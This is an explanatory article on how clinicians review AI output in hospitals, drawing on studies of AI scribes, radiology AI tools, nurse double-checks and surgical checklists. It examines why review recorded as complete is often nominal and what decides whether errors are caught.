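# Human review of AI output in hospitals: why the same required check is thorough in one team and nominal in another

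## What a hospital asks for when it requires a person to check AI output

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft clinical notes and letters, mark suspicious areas on scans and warn that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They often require a clinician to examine this output and accept, change or reject it before it is used in care, a step called human-in-the-loop review. According to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, clinicians who used to write the message or make the diagnosis themselves now judge a machine's version of it, acting as the "final filter" before it affects a patient. The agency adds that the arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

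The instruction to check AI output is usually short. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to ensure that users "review and approve any product outputs prior to further actions". Software can record the approval as a click or an electronic signature, and this recorded act is the sign-off. The sign-off does not show how well the clinician reviewed the output, or whether they reviewed it at all, because reviewing happens mostly in their head.

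### From the consultation to the next reader

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to sign. Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, describe its use in the outpatient clinics of one academic health system. The clinician asks everyone in the room for consent, presses a record button in the phone version of the hospital's record system, conducts the visit and presses stop. A draft usually appears less than a minute later, either as a whole note or as parts of one, such as the history, the examination and the plan.

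*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes what happens in that minute. The phone turns sound into numbers. Speech-recognition software estimates which words the numbers most probably represent, and may also estimate who spoke them. A language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, then turns the transcript into a note in the required format. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output. If the doctor feels a swollen gland but doesn't mention it aloud, the draft will probably omit it. If the software attributes the doctor's question "any chest pain?" to the patient, the note may record chest pain as a symptom.

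The clinician sees finished prose under familiar headings. Products differ in what else they let the clinician see. Clinicians in the paediatric study *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* (2025) used both the hospital's record system and a separate web portal from the vendor. NHS England advises buyers to ask whether the user can open the transcript and how long the product keeps the audio. There is no common standard for either, according to *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (2026).

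A proper check compares the draft with a source. For what people said, the source is the recording. The transcript is quicker to search, but it is also AI output. For the drugs a patient already takes, the sources are the medication list and the patient. For an examination finding that nobody spoke aloud, the source is the clinician who made the finding, or a second examination. The easiest source to reach is the clinician's own memory of the visit, which is decent five minutes later but much worse at the end of a full clinic. AHRQ suggests that scribes may weaken that memory further, because people remember what they wrote better than what they read.

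Official instructions rarely specify which source a clinician should check a draft against. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 documents from regulators and health bodies in several countries, including 13 written about scribes. Those 13 treated checking by the clinician as the central safeguard, but few stated how long a careful check should take. Even firmly worded professional standards did not specify whether the clinician should compare the draft with memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient. *For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology, reports that editing a draft took a mean of 4.5 minutes in simulations, several times longer than the software takes to produce one.

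After checking the text, the clinician signs it. For letters, NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests a closing line stating that the letter "has been reviewed" by the professional who takes responsibility for it. After sign-off, the hospital may delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool's accuracy. Deletion protects privacy but removes the best evidence of what people said. Ontario's privacy commissioner, in guidance that Atiku analysed, wants the software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until somebody has reviewed it.

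The next clinician to open the note, perhaps on another ward or a year later, reads it as a record of what happened, including any errors left in it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 test consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the 565 drafts. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the draft included a physical-examination section describing the rash. The consultations were recorded and scripted, with no real patients, and the study did not measure how many of the errors a signing clinician would have caught. In live care, some errors do reach the record. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened at a British general practice, where an AI tool's factual errors entered a patient's record although tools of that class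 require a clinician's review first.

### What checking involves for text, images and advice

A clinician reviewing drafted text needs to check both that the consultation supports each statement and that the draft includes whatever mattered in the consultation. Reading the draft from top to bottom catches some unsupported statements but very few omissions.

When the output is an image finding, its source is on the same screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that examines head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist checks the highlights by looking at them and deciding whether they are blood. To check for bleeding that the software missed, the radiologist also has to read the rest of the scan, which is almost as much work as reading it without the software.

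Diagnostic advice often has no single source to check it against. A sepsis warning is a probability, and the clinician can test it only by examining the patient, reviewing the observations and blood results, and forming a separate judgment, often with little insight into how the software produced the warning. Some advice is easier to check. If a prescribing system warns that two drugs interact, the doctor can look them up in a drug reference and confirm or refute the warning in about a minute.

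### Consult, notice, correct

One of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used was about chest pain. The patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible on the recording, but one scribe's draft lists a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so that line could lead a doctor to withhold it.

Review stops this error only if the clinician completes three steps. The clinician must consult the patient, an existing allergy list or a clear memory of the answer, since the recording is no help here. They must then notice that this source and the draft disagree. Finally, they must correct the draft, and any copy the software has already placed elsewhere in the record, before anyone acts on the error. The interception rate is the share of AI errors that review detects and corrects before they take effect. A later section shows how to calculate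 it.

A reviewer can consult a source and still miss the discrepancy. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, cite human-factors experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Reviewers who do notice an error may still fail to correct it. Gaube and colleagues say successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the reviewer can identify them, and whether the available means of intervening work. A clinician who spots the false allergy but cannot edit the field where the software put it has met only the first two conditions.

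An attentive reader has a good chance of catching some errors from general knowledge alone. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a cardiology clinic using an AI scribe in Dutch, which turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". The clinic also caught a draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy, which is outside a cardiologist's scope. The aspirin allergy error is more dangerous because it looks like any other line in a note.

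None of the three steps appears in a sign-off log, which holds only a name, a time and the approved document. A doctor who questioned the patient again and a doctor who approved the draft as soon as it opened leave the same entry. Comparing the draft with the signed version helps a little, since a changed sentence means that somebody noticed something. But an unchanged sentence may be correct, or it may be wrong and unread, and finding out which also requires the source. For *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), researchers at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne collected the transcript of each consultation, the uncorrected AI draft and the final note in the patient's record. A hospital that deletes its recordings and transcripts at sign-off cannot make that comparison later.

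### Kinds of review

In a substantive review, the clinician compares the output with the source it should match, which may be the patient, the record, the recording or the image. A nominal review is sign-off without that comparison. The distinction depends on what the reviewer did, so even a careful person can carry out a nominal review. For example, a doctor might read every sentence of a draft to check that it is grammatical and makes sense, but never compare it with a source. This does no harm if the draft happens to be right. Comparing the output with memory is a borderline case, closer to substantive review right after the visit than at the end of the day.

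Checks also differ in what the reviewer knows beforehand. An independent check is a second check made without first seeing or hearing the first answer. A primed check is made after the reviewer has received information that may influence the result. A radiologist who writes down a reading of the head CT before switching on the AI's highlights has made an independent check, while one who opens the scan with the highlights showing makes a primed one. A primed check can still be substantive, because the radiologist may study the whole image carefully. Review of drafted notes is almost always primed, because the draft is the thing under review.

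Priming matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. The definition Lyell and colleagues use covers both seeking and processing information, which correspond to the first two steps of interception. A reviewer with this bias may never open the drug reference, or may open it and fail to take in what is there. Lyell and colleagues consider the causes unsettled. Some experiments link wrongly accepting advice to gathering less information, while others find the same error in people who gathered all of it. AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system, especially one that is rarely wrong. This suggests that a more accurate scribe's remaining errors could be harder to catch.

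### Errors of commission and omission

A reviewer commits an error of commission by accepting something false. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites an example involving computer readings of electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted its reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

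An error of omission is a failure to notice what the AI left out. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (The Next Web, 2026) reports one such case, collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. A consultant (a senior hospital doctor) told a patient to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication, but the AI summary left out the instruction. Every sentence in such a summary can still be true. The equivalent error in prescribing occurs when a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug because no alert appeared.

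"Omission" and "commission" also describe the AI's own mistakes, as in *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* (2026), and the AI's error can differ in type from the reviewer's. In another of Healthwatch's cases, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had demyelination. The software made an error of omission, but a clinician who signed the result would have made an error of commission by accepting a false statement.

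Omissions are probably the harder kind of error to catch. *For the record* explains that the reviewer has to recognise what is absent, with nothing on the page to correct. It is less clear how common omissions are. They made up between 54% and 86% of scribe errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compared, but 23.1% in their own count. According to their analysis, differences in how strictly auditors judge an error could produce a gap of that size. Even at the lower figure, omissions are close to a quarter of the errors, and a clinician who only reads what is on the screen will have difficulty finding them.

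Two wards can use the same AI scribe under the same policy and sign every note, so their logs will look alike even if only one of them checks the drafts against the patient and the record. The practical question is what determines whether reviewers catch the errors when the policy is identical and every output is signed. Researchers have rarely given two teams the same AI output to review, so much of the evidence comes from individual clinicians, simulated tasks, and double checks that hospitals required long before AI.

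## Two-nurse medication checks: high compliance, few independent checks

Hospitals required second checks of risky work decades before they had AI output to review. A common one in children's hospitals is the double-check, where a second nurse verifies a medicine before the first nurse gives it. Children's doses often depend on body weight, and a sick child is unlikely to point out an obvious mistake. Researchers have observed these checks in person, so there is evidence of what nurses did as well as what they signed.

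### Nine wards of a children's hospital

Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, followed 298 nurses in a Sydney hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Observers with nursing or pharmacy training shadowed the nurses and recorded each dose, including how the second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the observations with the child's medication chart and counted the errors.

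Hospital policy required an independent check of most medicines. The second nurse had to verify the order, the dose, the calculation and the prepared drug without first hearing the details from the first nurse. The policy explained this step by step and included a flow chart. Of the 3,563 observed doses that required this check, 93.5% had a complete check involving a second nurse, but only 36 doses (1.0%) had an independent one. For 92.5% of the doses, the check was primed, meaning that the first nurse told the second what to expect on at least one step, for instance by naming the drug. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

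The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the other doses had 71. These rates are high partly because the count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose could have several errors. The reviewer judged that about one dose in nine had errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm.

Westbrook and colleagues summarise the comparison as an odds ratio. Of the 1,577 doses for which double-checking was optional, nurses chose to double-check 416. An error occurred in 109 of these and not in the other 307, so the odds of an error were 109/307, or 0.36. Among the 1,161 doses that one nurse checked alone, the odds were 391/770, or 0.51. Dividing 0.36 by 0.51 gives an odds ratio of about 0.70, where 1 would mean no difference. Adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances changed it only to 0.71,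 with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data) of 0.54 to 0.95. An odds ratio of 0.71 doesn't mean 29% fewer doses with errors. The share with an error was 26% instead of 34%, a drop of a bit over a fifth.

Where policy required the check, the odds ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.21. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a cut of about a third in the odds of an error to a rise of about a fifth. The study did not find a benefit, but it does not rule one out. The interval is wide because only 231 of the doses that required the check went without a complete one.

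### Were the voluntary checks better?

The study can't show that voluntary checks work and mandatory ones don't, because the nurses chose which doses to double-check. They did so more often when they had under two years' experience and when they weren't multitasking. The researchers adjusted for both, but they didn't measure how unsure a nurse felt or how awkward a particular dose was to prepare. A nurse with time to fetch a colleague may also have had time to measure the dose properly.

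The medicines differed too. The optional group included creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, while every intravenous drug was in the mandatory group, where the error rate was twice as high. The intervals around 0.89 and 0.71 also mostly overlap, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Independence can't explain it either, because only seven of the 416 voluntary checks were independent. If the voluntary checks did prevent errors, they did so even though nearly all of them were primed. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that clinical judgment may explain the difference, because nurses ask for a second look when a dose worries them. This is only a hypothesis, since nobody recorded why nurses asked.

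Wards under the same policy behaved differently. The odds that nurses did a required double-check were about twice as high on the orthopaedic ward as on the study's reference ward. The odds varied more for optional checks, from 0.31 to 1.94 times those on the reference ward. Nurses were also less likely to double-check when they used the electronic medication system, possibly because both nurses had to log on to sign.

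Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. Westbrook and colleagues estimate that, at the hospital's usual volume, this adds up to about 133 nurse-hours a day and costs about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

### What happens when the check is independent

At another children's hospital, nurses checked independently for 30% of doses, compared with the 1% above. Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy (2014) measured this in *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* by observing whether nurses followed each step of the procedure. Adherence differed between weekdays and weekends. Most studies don't show whether the second check was independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that researchers often measure adherence by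 whether someone documented a second check, rather than by how the nurses did it. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers prevent more errors than one.

Simulations can get closer to an answer because the researchers know where the errors are. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to double-check or single-check medicines in a scenario with planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs (33%) detected errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs (9%). Those counts give an odds ratio of 5, but with so few pairs the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 28. Most nurses in both groups missed the errors. In some double-checking pairs,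 the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured them.

Another randomised simulation, published in March 2026, compared independent double-checks with single checks among 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses detected 77.7% of planted errors with independent double-checks and 66.3% when checking alone. Only nurses with at least five years' experience did better with a partner. Less experienced nurses caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they worked alone, apparently because they relied on the second checker.

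So independence probably helps some people under test conditions, but evidence from routine care is less encouraging. Patient Safety Solutions summarises a 2024 study of 37,968 high-risk doses in a children's intensive care unit, where independent double-checks did not reduce medication events, length of stay or deaths compared with single checks. Each double-check took 9.7 minutes, compared with just under two for a single check. Given the Sydney findings, though, some of those double-checks may have been independent in the policy but not at the bedside.

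Two nurses can check the right step and still miss the error in it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers counted 29 errors that nurses had made before the double-check and could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the two nurses checked the step that contained the error, but neither recognised it.

### Operating theatres: the ticked box and the video

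Unlike a two-nurse check, the surgical safety checklist requires a whole team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre, and to say aloud details such as the patient's name and the planned operation. It is relevant here because researchers have compared the hospital's record of the checklist with what the team did.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared medical records with video and sound recordings of 45 operations in one Danish gynaecology theatre. Teams completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the recordings. The table gives results for a few individual items.

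| Checklist item | Marked complete in the record | Completed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm patient's identity before the first cut | 100% | 100% |
| Introduce the team | 96% | 7% |
| Consider preventive antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Confirm patient's position before the first cut | 96% | 0% |

Some of that gap comes from strict scoring. An item got credit only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a silent check of the anaesthesia machine got none. Staff counted the sponges and instruments in every operation, but often too early to qualify. The recordings show that a tick in the record was poor evidence that the team had discussed the item, but not that half the safety work was missing.

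Differences between hospitals can be very large. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports on 294 operations observed in five UK hospitals where the checklist was mandatory. When teams attempted the pause before the first cut, they communicated all the required information between 15% and 83% of the time, depending on the hospital. Surgical specialty made no difference to how often teams attempted the checklist, and the researchers pointed to hospital culture as an explanation. But *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), which covered 854 observations in ten hospitals, found differences between specialties on most checklist elements.

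Two neighbouring hospitals in Auckland provide the closest comparison. *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance* (Hannam, Glass and colleagues, 2013) compared 100 operations at each. One hospital had introduced the checklist as a World Health Organization (WHO) pilot site, and its teams carried out the check before anaesthesia in 96% of operations. The other had worked the checklist into its existing routine independently, and its teams carried out the check in 31%. Yet staff from two or more of the professional groups took part more often at the second hospital, where surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the leading of the checklist. At the pilot site, nurses always led it. A manager looking only at completion rates would have rated the pilot site higher, despite its lower participation across professional groups.

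### A mandate without a fall in deaths

The surgical safety checklist owes its reputation largely to a 2009 study in eight hospitals, where in-hospital deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the checklist was introduced. Ontario then made hospitals publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), and complications hardly changed. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010.

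A modest benefit would fit those figures. A halving of deaths would not.

Defenders of the checklist replied that Ontario had tested a mandate, not the checklist itself. In an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted the compliance figures. In a 2019 debate with Urbach and Justin Dimick, *Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Alex Haynes, who led the 2009 study, and the surgeon Atul Gawande objected to the short follow-up and to the many minor day-surgery cases, in which few patients die anyway. They also cited programmes with more support. In Scotland, surgical deaths fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no such change among patients who did not have surgery. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals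 that completed a programme of coaching and team training.

Urbach and Dimick answered that South Carolina as a whole showed no effect, and that hospitals able to finish a demanding programme differ from those that drop out. The same problem arose with the nurses who chose which doses to double-check. Haynes and Gawande accepted that the teams most capable of improving are the most likely to use a checklist well, but argued that such teams still need a tool. On this evidence, the supported programmes look better than a mandate alone, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the checklist rather than the training or the hospitals themselves.

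### From a second nurse to an AI draft

The gap between what staff record and what they do is the finding that applies most directly to AI review. A hospital that counts sign-offs on AI drafts has the same kind of figure that Ontario published, and the Danish recordings are a good reason to distrust it. Judging by the Sydney wards, even detailed written instructions may not change how people check.

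The finding of no added benefit applies much less well to AI review. The Sydney study compared two nurses with one, so a trained person had already handled and checked every dose. The clinician who reviews an AI draft is often the first person to check it. Evidence that a second human check adds little doesn't show how much the first one adds, and removing the first could leave nobody checking the draft.

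Each nurse may also assume that the other will catch a mistake, and a junior nurse may hesitate to contradict a senior one. A clinician reviewing an AI draft alone has no colleague to defer to, though automation bias may have a similar effect.

Independent checks are also harder to arrange with AI. The second nurse can work from the vial and the chart, and the check stays independent as long as the first nurse doesn't mention the details. An AI draft can influence reviewers as soon as they open it, so it has to be withheld at first, for example until the clinician has recorded a judgment. With a scan, this means the radiologist has to do one unaided reading. With a visit note, the clinician would have to write down at least the main findings and the plan before seeing the draft, which would take up some of the time the AI scribe was bought to save.

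## Three radiology departments in one hospital and their AI tools

Radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital already read each image unaided and formed a judgment before turning to an AI tool's result. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched them diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and estimate how mature children's bones were. The lung department regularly weighed the AI's results against its own judgment, while the other two rarely let them affect a diagnosis. This is the closest available comparison between teams, although each team used a different tool for a different task.

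The researchers call the hospital Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists, and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses made with and without AI. They also held 33 interviews, 12 of them formal and the rest during work or short breaks. Urbanside's radiologists taught trainees and often explained their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could follow it more easily.

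| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | CT scan, viewed in thin slices | Eight mammogram images, half of them 3D | One X-ray of the hand |
| AI result | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes over suspected abnormalities | An age in years and months, rated normal or abnormal |
| When radiologists saw it | On a click, after their own reading | On a click, after their own reading | After their own reading, but already entered in the draft report |
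| How often it differed from their judgment | In most cases | In the large majority of cases | In about two-thirds of cases |
| Usual response | Examined each mark and often revised the diagnosis | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed their mind |

### How the lung radiologists checked a result

A lung nodule is a small spot of tissue that may be an early cancer. On a CT scan, a blood vessel in cross-section can look much the same, so the radiologist follows each spot through the neighbouring slices to see whether it continues like a vessel or stops like a nodule. One scan may show hundreds of harmless white spots, and ribs can hide parts of the lung.

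After this search, the radiologist clicked an icon to display the AI's circles. The tool usually marked extra spots and sometimes left out a nodule the radiologist had found, and it gave no reasons for either.

The lung radiologists responded with what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices, the steps by which experts relate an AI result to their own judgment. Dr T, for example, finished reading a scan, then opened the AI result and found three marks on spots he had not flagged. He went back to examine each spot and tried to work out what the tool had responded to and how that fitted with what he had seen. To examine a spot, radiologists in the department would zoom in, scroll through the surrounding slices, change the contrast to judge how dense it was, and open older scans to see whether it had grown. Dr T then decided on each mark separately, overruling one and adding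 the other two to his diagnosis.

The radiologist's review was substantive because he compared every mark with the image. He checked the tool's marks and also used them to check his own reading. Nobody established whether the two added spots, or the third, were nodules.

The radiologists did this extra work even though they already had too much to do. The study doesn't report how many minutes it took, only that they kept choosing to do it. Dr F thought it was worth the time because he knew his own limitations. When the AI result for one scan failed to load, Dr V messaged the technician, then phoned, and read another case while she waited. She wrote the report without AI only after learning that the service was down.

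### Breast images and bone age

Each breast radiologist assessed over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on the average case. Like the lung tool, their AI tool was an add-on from a large equipment vendor that the hospital had used for several years. When the tool and the radiologists differed, it was usually because the tool had marked additional areas. The radiologists looked briefly at the marked tissue, decided it was a false alarm and moved on; one of them said, "I blow so many things off."

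They gave no more weight to a missing mark. A radiologist who was worried about an area would go ahead with a biopsy even if the tool had found nothing there. That seems sensible when a missed cancer does so much more harm than an unnecessary test, but unnecessary tests still burden patients. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about an area the tool had not marked, and a week later a colleague looked at the new images and judged it benign. Trusting the tool might have spared that patient a second visit. Without long-term follow-up, the study can't show how many cancers would have been missed if radiologists had always trusted the tool when it marked nothing.

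Estimating bone age is a simpler task. Doctors use bone age when deciding whether to give a child growth hormone, and the radiologist estimates it by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. Urbanside's paediatric radiologists were keen on the AI tool, which arrived in 2018 and had agreed with specialists on "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of published test cases. But the tool gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, and radiologists trained to match whole years could not tell how it had worked out the months.

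Dr D judged one child to be between 8 and 9, and the tool put the age closer to 10. She said she would try to find out why. She went back to the X-ray and the book, saw nothing new, and kept her estimate.

### Ignoring, accepting and looking again

Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung department's approach "engaged augmentation", in which experts integrate the AI's result with their own knowledge. They describe the other two departments as unengaged and say the radiologists there mostly accepted or ignored the results blindly. The cases they report support only the claim about ignoring. The breast radiologists ignored results, but the bone-age radiologists looked again, learned nothing new and usually kept their own answer. The paper has no example of anyone accepting an AI result unexamined.

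The closest examples come from *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier account of the same fieldwork. The software had already entered its bone age estimate in the report, so a radiologist who signed without changing it had accepted it. Radiologists corrected the estimate in over 68% of cases. One accepted the software's figure of 14 years 2 months after making his own estimate of 14 years, because the normal variation at that age is far larger than two months.

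The 68% correction rate is a poor measure of errors caught. The corrections ranged from one month to two and a half years, and a one-month correction may be little more than rounding. The tool also influenced some radiologists in ways that this rate doesn't measure. One had started giving ages in years and months because the AI did. In the earlier paper, where she is called Nadia, Dr D said she sometimes moved her estimate closer to the machine's.

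### Other explanations for the difference

According to Lebovitz and colleagues, the lung department made use of AI because its radiologists interrogated the results. But the department may not have differed so clearly from the others. Lebovitz's 2019 paper groups it with the breast department, saying that radiologists in both paused briefly over the AI's marks and rarely made a meaningful change to the diagnosis. In that paper, the paediatric radiologists questioned their tool most. The later paper covers about twice as many diagnoses, so the researchers may have noticed a difference that was hard to see at first. However, neither paper reports how many diagnoses each department changed, so readers can't tell which account is more accurate.

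It is also hard to tell interrogation from dismissal. Dr F, in the lung department, looked quickly at two marks and recognised them as normal bone. Dr Z, in the breast department, dismissed a mark because earlier images showed that the mass had been there for years. The study treats Dr F's response as interrogation and Dr Z's as ignoring the AI, but both radiologists rejected marks for specific reasons they could see in the images.

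If the lung radiologists did check more, team habits are only one possible cause. A CT scan gives the radiologist a lot to check with, since other slices, other contrast settings and older scans may show something the first reading missed. The bone-age radiologist had one X-ray and one book, and had just looked at both. The form of the result also matters, because a circle shows where to look, while an age of 9 or 10 years doesn't point to any particular bone. Software that highlights the parts of the X-ray behind the estimate existed at the time, but Urbanside had not installed it.

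The lung and breast tools are more alike, because both marked places on an image without giving reasons. The obvious difference between the two departments is time, although the study gives no average for a lung scan to compare with the breast department's three minutes. The tools may also have differed in quality, but nobody measured how many of each tool's marks were false. Few women who attend screening have cancer, so if a tool marks most mammograms, nearly all its marks will be wrong. A radiologist who has seen this for years has good reason to dismiss marks quickly. The lung radiologists, however, said that their tool occasionally found something real that they had overlooked.

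The consequences of an error also differed. A missed cancer can kill, whereas a bone age estimate that is off by a year often leaves the child in the same normal range.

Lebovitz and colleagues found no real difference in attitudes to AI between the departments. They suggest that three things influence whether radiologists question a tool's results: how much the tool reduces their uncertainty, how rushed they are, and how much the images let them investigate. These are plausible, but the three departments differed in all of them at once, so the study can't separate their effects from each other or from the effects of team habits. It also didn't establish which diagnoses were correct, so it can't show what share of AI errors any department caught.

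### Two opposite failures

When a radiologist ignores the AI, its false marks waste some time but harm nobody, and its correct marks do no good. A radiologist who accepts every mark benefits from the correct ones but passes on all the errors. An experiment described later tested this uncritical acceptance with deliberately false suggestions on mammograms.

The interception rate can be misleading on its own. A radiologist who rejects every mark without looking at it will stop every false one, but will also discard any cancer that only the tool found.

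Which failure does more damage depends on who tends to be right when the radiologist and the AI disagree, and two studies from 2025 had opposite results. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a comparison from Singapore, consultants' readings differed from the AI's 319 times. The AI was right in 174 of these cases (55%), including 157 in which the consultant had missed a cancer. Among junior residents, the AI was right in 67% of disagreements. Radiologists who ignored this tool would have missed cancers that it detected. However, the test images must have included far more cancers than an ordinary screening list, so missed cancers would account for much less of the disagreement in routine screening.

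*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones break easily. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. Most of the AI's errors were missed fractures, so a doctor who accepted its results without checking would have left broken bones undiagnosed. The comparison favours the humans, since five radiologists who agree are more reliable than one.

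### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The software at Urbanside dates from 2019 or earlier, and newer products may be more accurate or easier to question. Recent studies still find that some radiologists check AI results closely and others hardly at all, a difference that appears among colleagues who use the same tool as well as between departments.

*Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) draws on 43 interviews at a public hospital in Brisbane before, during and after the introduction of AI for chest CT scans. One consultant looked for nodules first and then compared them with the software's findings. Another used the AI to spot things, then returned to the ordinary scan to decide what they were. A third had usually finished the report before opening the AI result and tended not to change the report afterwards. A fourth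 usually ignored the tool because "you have to verify each little dot". One consultant held reports back for hours to avoid signing them before the AI's images arrived.

These radiologists were reading the same kind of scan as the lung department at Urbanside and could scroll, zoom and compare in the same way. So rich images are not enough to make people check. The Brisbane tool may simply have been worse, since its users complained of false alarms, clutter and results that didn't always appear. The evidence is weaker than Urbanside's in one respect, because the researchers asked radiologists what they did instead of watching them work. Although the paper is recent, a small group at the hospital first tried the tool in 2021.

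An older German study by Jussupow and colleagues found a similar mix among 14 radiologists using stroke-detection software in one hospital. Some evaluated the AI's result whether or not it matched their own, some valued it when it confirmed their finding, and others saw no benefit in it (summarised in Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024, *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*).

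Radiologists in Thailand described a routine closer to the lung department's. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 who had used AI for chest X-rays every day for about four years. One said she would recheck any spot where the AI flagged something she hadn't seen. Another said that she and her colleagues had learned which findings the tool often got wrong and checked those again. These are also self-reports, and people may describe their working habits as more careful than they usually are.

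*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, found much lower trust in a tool that looks for bleeding in the head. Half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only two trusted it when it didn't. Radiologists can distrust a result and still check it carefully, so this doesn't show that they ignored the tool's results. But a third said the time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, much as the breast radiologists at Urbanside had concluded. In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025), one radiologist said that too many clicks would be reason enough to stop using such a tool.

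The largest recent source of records on what radiologists did is *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). It covers a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, at eight sites of one health system. The sites adopted the tool between 2019 and 2022, and the records run to August 2024. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped looking so hard, since either would lower the rejection rate.

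Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. In the fifth year, those near the top of the range rejected about half, while the median radiologist rejected none. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month and the AI flagged about 11% of scans, or roughly seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 13% probability of rejecting a flag, about 38% of those with seven flags would reject none in a given year, and about 5% would reject three or more.

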